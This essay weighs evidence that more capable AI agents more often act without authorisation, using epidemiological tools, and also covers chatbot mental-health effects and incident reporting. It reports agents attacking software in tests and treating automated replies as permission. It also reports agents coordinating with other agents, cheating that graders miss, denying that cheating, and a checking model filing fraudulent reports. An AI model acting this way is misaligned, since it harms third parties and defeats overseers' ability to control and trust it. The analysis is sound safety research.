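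Testers also have to decide what counts as authorised. Help Net Security reports that Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. A tester who accepted the reply as permission would report a lower rate for Astra, just as the way borderline tumours are counted changes the published figure for the dioxin rats.

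OpenAI built its test from what it had learned about the Hugging Face break-in. A company can train a model to avoid a failure it knows about, but the model may still fail in a slightly different situation. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) also draws on earlier incidents but uses different scenarios from OpenAI's. Outsiders can't tell which test better predicts Astra's behaviour in ordinary use.

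### Confounders

The models differ in more than capability. Developers train their models differently and change their methods between versions, and AISI thinks the details of training strongly affect how often a model cheats. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist quoted in Financiarul, has proposed one way this could happen. During training, an automatic grader rewards a model for finishing a task. If the grader does not detect cheating, it rewards the model anyway, which makes cheating more likely next time. OpenAI has observed part of this. When one of its agents took hospital data without permission, the AI model grading the task did not consistently flag the behaviour. If Bengio is right, better graders could lower the rate of cheating while capability kept rising.

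Thousands of runs can't remove this confounder, because they measure each model more precisely without adding models. The September figures come from three models, which can be ranked in six possible orders. Even if capability made no difference, there would be a one in six chance of the rates rising with it.

AISI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and in July it deliberately allowed internet access, so the rates are weak evidence about products on sale. These conditions matter less when comparing models tested in the same way, but the July test has other problems. Some runs had faulty instructions that led the agent to believe the task had no legitimate solution. If Mythos 5 received more of those runs than the other models, it would look worse for that reason alone. However, AISI notes that agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions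 they needed.

The July runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left. The nine bad runs out of 43 may therefore be closer to one outbreak than to nine separate cases. The five models with clean records averaged only about nine runs each, and a model that overstepped in 8% of runs would complete nine without overstepping almost half the time.

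Anthropic's replays have a different weakness. They all started from a point in Mythos 5's own record, and Anthropic presumably chose that point because the attack came next. Another model might reach a similar point by a different route, or never reach one.

Disclosure can make newer models look worse. Companies looked harder for incidents after the Hugging Face break-in, much as better diagnosis might have raised the number of recorded lung cancers. In October, OpenAI published four incidents from June, three of which it had discovered only in August or September. A fair comparison would require searching old records with the new tools, and AISI is auditing its past tests. Companies can also keep quiet about incidents. Casper and colleagues recall that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened users in 2023, and that Microsoft never published a report explaining why.

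A model may also behave differently because it has noticed that it is in a simulation, which AISI calls the main limitation of its September test. In October AISI tested how much this matters for Mythos 5. According to The Indian Express, its researchers repeatedly edited the model's summary of its work to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The rate of attacks did not fall. Mythos 5 often agreed that an attack would cause harm and then carried it out, or wrongly concluded that the target was simulated. A confused model should sometimes make the opposite mistake too, but Mythos 5 never mistook a simulated target for a real one, so its errors look more like reasoning towards a convenient answer than confusion.

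### The nine viewpoints

| Viewpoint | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Astra completed 4.6 times as many attacks as Sol in one test, but Sol overstepped far more in another | Weak |
| Consistency | Three tests point towards the claim and two do not | Weak |
| Specificity | Nobody can yet separate capability from the other ways in which models differ | Untestable so far |
| Temporality | A model has its abilities before the test begins | Supported |
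| Gradient | Rates of 0, 6.3 and 29.2% in three successive OpenAI models, but no trend across developers | Weak |
| Plausibility | A more capable agent can find and carry out more routes to its goal | Supported |
| Coherence | Developers also train newer models to behave better, which should lower the rate | Weak |
| Experiment | Testers have changed the instructions and the warnings, but not capability alone | Untestable so far |
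| Analogy | A simple program that circled for points in a boat-racing game also took a shortcut, with little capability | Weak |

Almost any claim about capability would meet the two supported viewpoints. The evidence would also rate poorly under GRADE. It would gain a level for a large ratio, but lose one because the tests disagree and another because simulations are indirect evidence, which leaves it at the lowest level. The evidence that some capable agents overstep in tests is much better, because AISI observed it directly.

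A better experiment would change a model's capability without changing its training. AISI has found that raising an agent's computing limit changes its measured capability. Testers could therefore run one model under several limits and count its attempts, which would hold training constant as a sibling study holds family constant. They would have to adjust for longer runs, which give an agent more chances to misbehave. They could also repeat AISI's September test on GPT-6.2 Astra, and a lower rate than its predecessor's would count against the claim.

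### How far this reaches

None of these figures is the probability of a catastrophe. Many accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe include a step in which it acts without authorisation, and testers have now seen several models do this. Pathologists who found abnormal cells in smokers' airways had also observed an intermediate step, but they already knew that thousands of smokers had developed lung cancer. The later steps towards an AI catastrophe, such as an agent gathering resources on a large scale and resisting attempts to stop it, are still largely conjecture.

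The record partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that people will catch such systems early. AISI stopped its test within about an hour of the alert, and a person refused the harmful code. But AISI says the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on someone being careful. OpenAI took months to find some of its incidents.

AISI is restricting internet access during tests and introducing monitoring that can block an action as it happens. It did not need to settle the claim about capability first, because both measures should help whether the cause is capability, training or an impossible task. Anyone deciding whether to restrict more capable models would need to know the cause, because better training might lower the rate instead.

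### Chatbots and mental health

Harm to the mental health of chatbot users is closer to an ordinary medical question, because hospitals and coroners already count the outcomes. In 2025, lawsuits and news reports described people who became delusional or died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots. These are case reports of outcomes that are common anyway. OpenAI said that year that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 ChatGPT users would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect. Deaths among users therefore cannot reveal a link the way thalidomide's malformations did, because those were otherwise rare.

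A chatbot may shape what an ill person believes without having caused the illness. People with psychosis had delusions about radio and television long before chatbots existed. A delusion about a chatbot may therefore be less specific evidence of harm than the combination of clots and low platelets after vaccination.

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users (about 1.2 million people) had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% (about 560,000) showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These figures have no comparison group. People may turn to a chatbot because they are already distressed, and OpenAI did not estimate how many of these users would have been in the same state without it.

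A trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, also published in 2025, did randomise people, assigning 981 participants to different kinds of chatbot and conversation for four weeks. Those who used the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it, but they had chosen how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use. Every participant had a chatbot, so the trial could not show what would have happened without one. It was also far too small to detect a rare illness. If one person in 4,000 develops psychosis each year, researchers would expect about one case in every fifty trials of that size and length.

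Chatbots may also help. In another 2025 trial, Dartmouth researchers gave adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder either a therapy chatbot or a place on a waiting list. Symptoms improved more in the chatbot group. That result may not apply to general chatbots, since the researchers designed theirs for treatment and supervised its use. Even so, anyone estimating the burden of a restriction has to include people who would lose some benefit.

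Companies and legislators acted before anyone had established whether chatbots raise the rate of these illnesses, let alone how. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s that November. Illinois banned the use of AI to provide therapy. California required companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users they know to be minors to take breaks.

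Most of these measures fit Hill's gradation, since a reminder or a crisis procedure imposes little burden. Character.AI's age limit takes more away from its users, but researchers could study its effect by comparing 17-year-olds with 18-year-olds before and after the change, much as Snow compared districts before and after a water company moved its intake. Some teenagers lie about their age or would switch to another chatbot, so the comparison would probably understate any effect.

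### Who has to report

Reports of suspected drug reactions go to a regulator that can investigate them. AI reporting is newer and narrower.

| | Drugs in the United States | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Manufacturers; doctors and patients may | Developers of the most powerful models, under laws in California and the EU |
| What they must report | Serious, unexpected reactions, even if nobody has proved the drug was responsible | Mainly serious harm |
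| Who can investigate | The FDA can inspect companies and order new studies | The EU's AI Office can demand information; AISI has access only by agreement with developers |
| How many people or runs were exposed | Researchers estimate it from sales or health records | Developers can count it from their own logs |

The second row matters most for the 2026 incidents, because an agent that attacks a stranger's software and fails may injure nobody. In October, three US standards and security agencies published voluntary practices that deal with such near misses. According to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, the practices define a "control incident" as a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches the limits on its task or on human oversight, and that no operator or attacker directed. The practices are aimed mainly at training and testing, so they would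 not cover a chatbot that encouraged somebody's delusion.

The same article, an opinion piece, calls for reports that record the agent's task, the limit it crossed, the evidence, how people contained it and what followed. If reports also included the developer's total number of runs, readers could calculate incident rates, which they can rarely do from drug reports.

Public collections such as the AI Incident Database gather news stories and voluntary submissions. Tempest-Walters calls these records essential but selective, since they cover only failures visible enough for someone to report. Asking the models does not fill this gap, because in AISI's cheating study they did not reliably admit to cheating and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

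### AI epidemiology

Tempest-Walters's "AI epidemiology" is meant to catch problems with workplace AI advice before they become incidents. A second AI model (the judge) scores how well the advice fits policy and research evidence. The method would reduce every exchange to eight fields, including how serious a mistake would be and what the professional did with the advice.

The only demonstration so far is small. The judge scored treatment plans for 19 invented rheumatology patients, each with one plan from GPT-3.5, one from GPT-4 and one from a board of specialists. It scored all 57 plans twice and gave the same score for fit with policy in 84% of cases and for fit with the evidence in 81%. Its ratings of how serious a mistake would be agreed in 88%, but about 84% agreement would be expected by chance because it rated 52 of the 57 plans as high risk.

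A judge can also give consistent scores that are wrong. The specialists' plans fitted policy best, but on evidence they scored no higher than those of GPT-3.5, an old model, and lower than those of GPT-4. The judge could credit only evidence that appeared in the official guideline, while the specialists gave short explanations and relied partly on research from elsewhere. Tempest-Walters acknowledges this and plans to test three things in order: whether the scores are reliable in real workplaces, whether they flag the outputs that human experts would flag, and whether low scores go with worse outcomes, such as harm to patients, which nobody yet knows.

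The framework's most useful lesson for other AI hazards may be that tests need a common standard. Tempest-Walters notes that early cholesterol tests varied too much between laboratories for researchers to compare populations reliably, until the CDC gave more than 500 laboratories a common reference. AISI and OpenAI have a similar problem, because their tests rank the same two models in opposite orders. With a shared set of tasks and an agreed definition of an unauthorised action, researchers could find out why.

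The framework would not help somebody using a chatbot alone, with no policy to check its advice against and nobody responsible for checking it. It also depends on the judge being reliable, and OpenAI's incidents give some reason for concern about that. In the 6 October incident, the model that was supposed to automatically check other results tried to submit fraudulent reports about them. A hospital's judge would have a narrower job, but the hospital should still compare the judge's scores with those of human experts before relying on them, as Tempest-Walters proposes.
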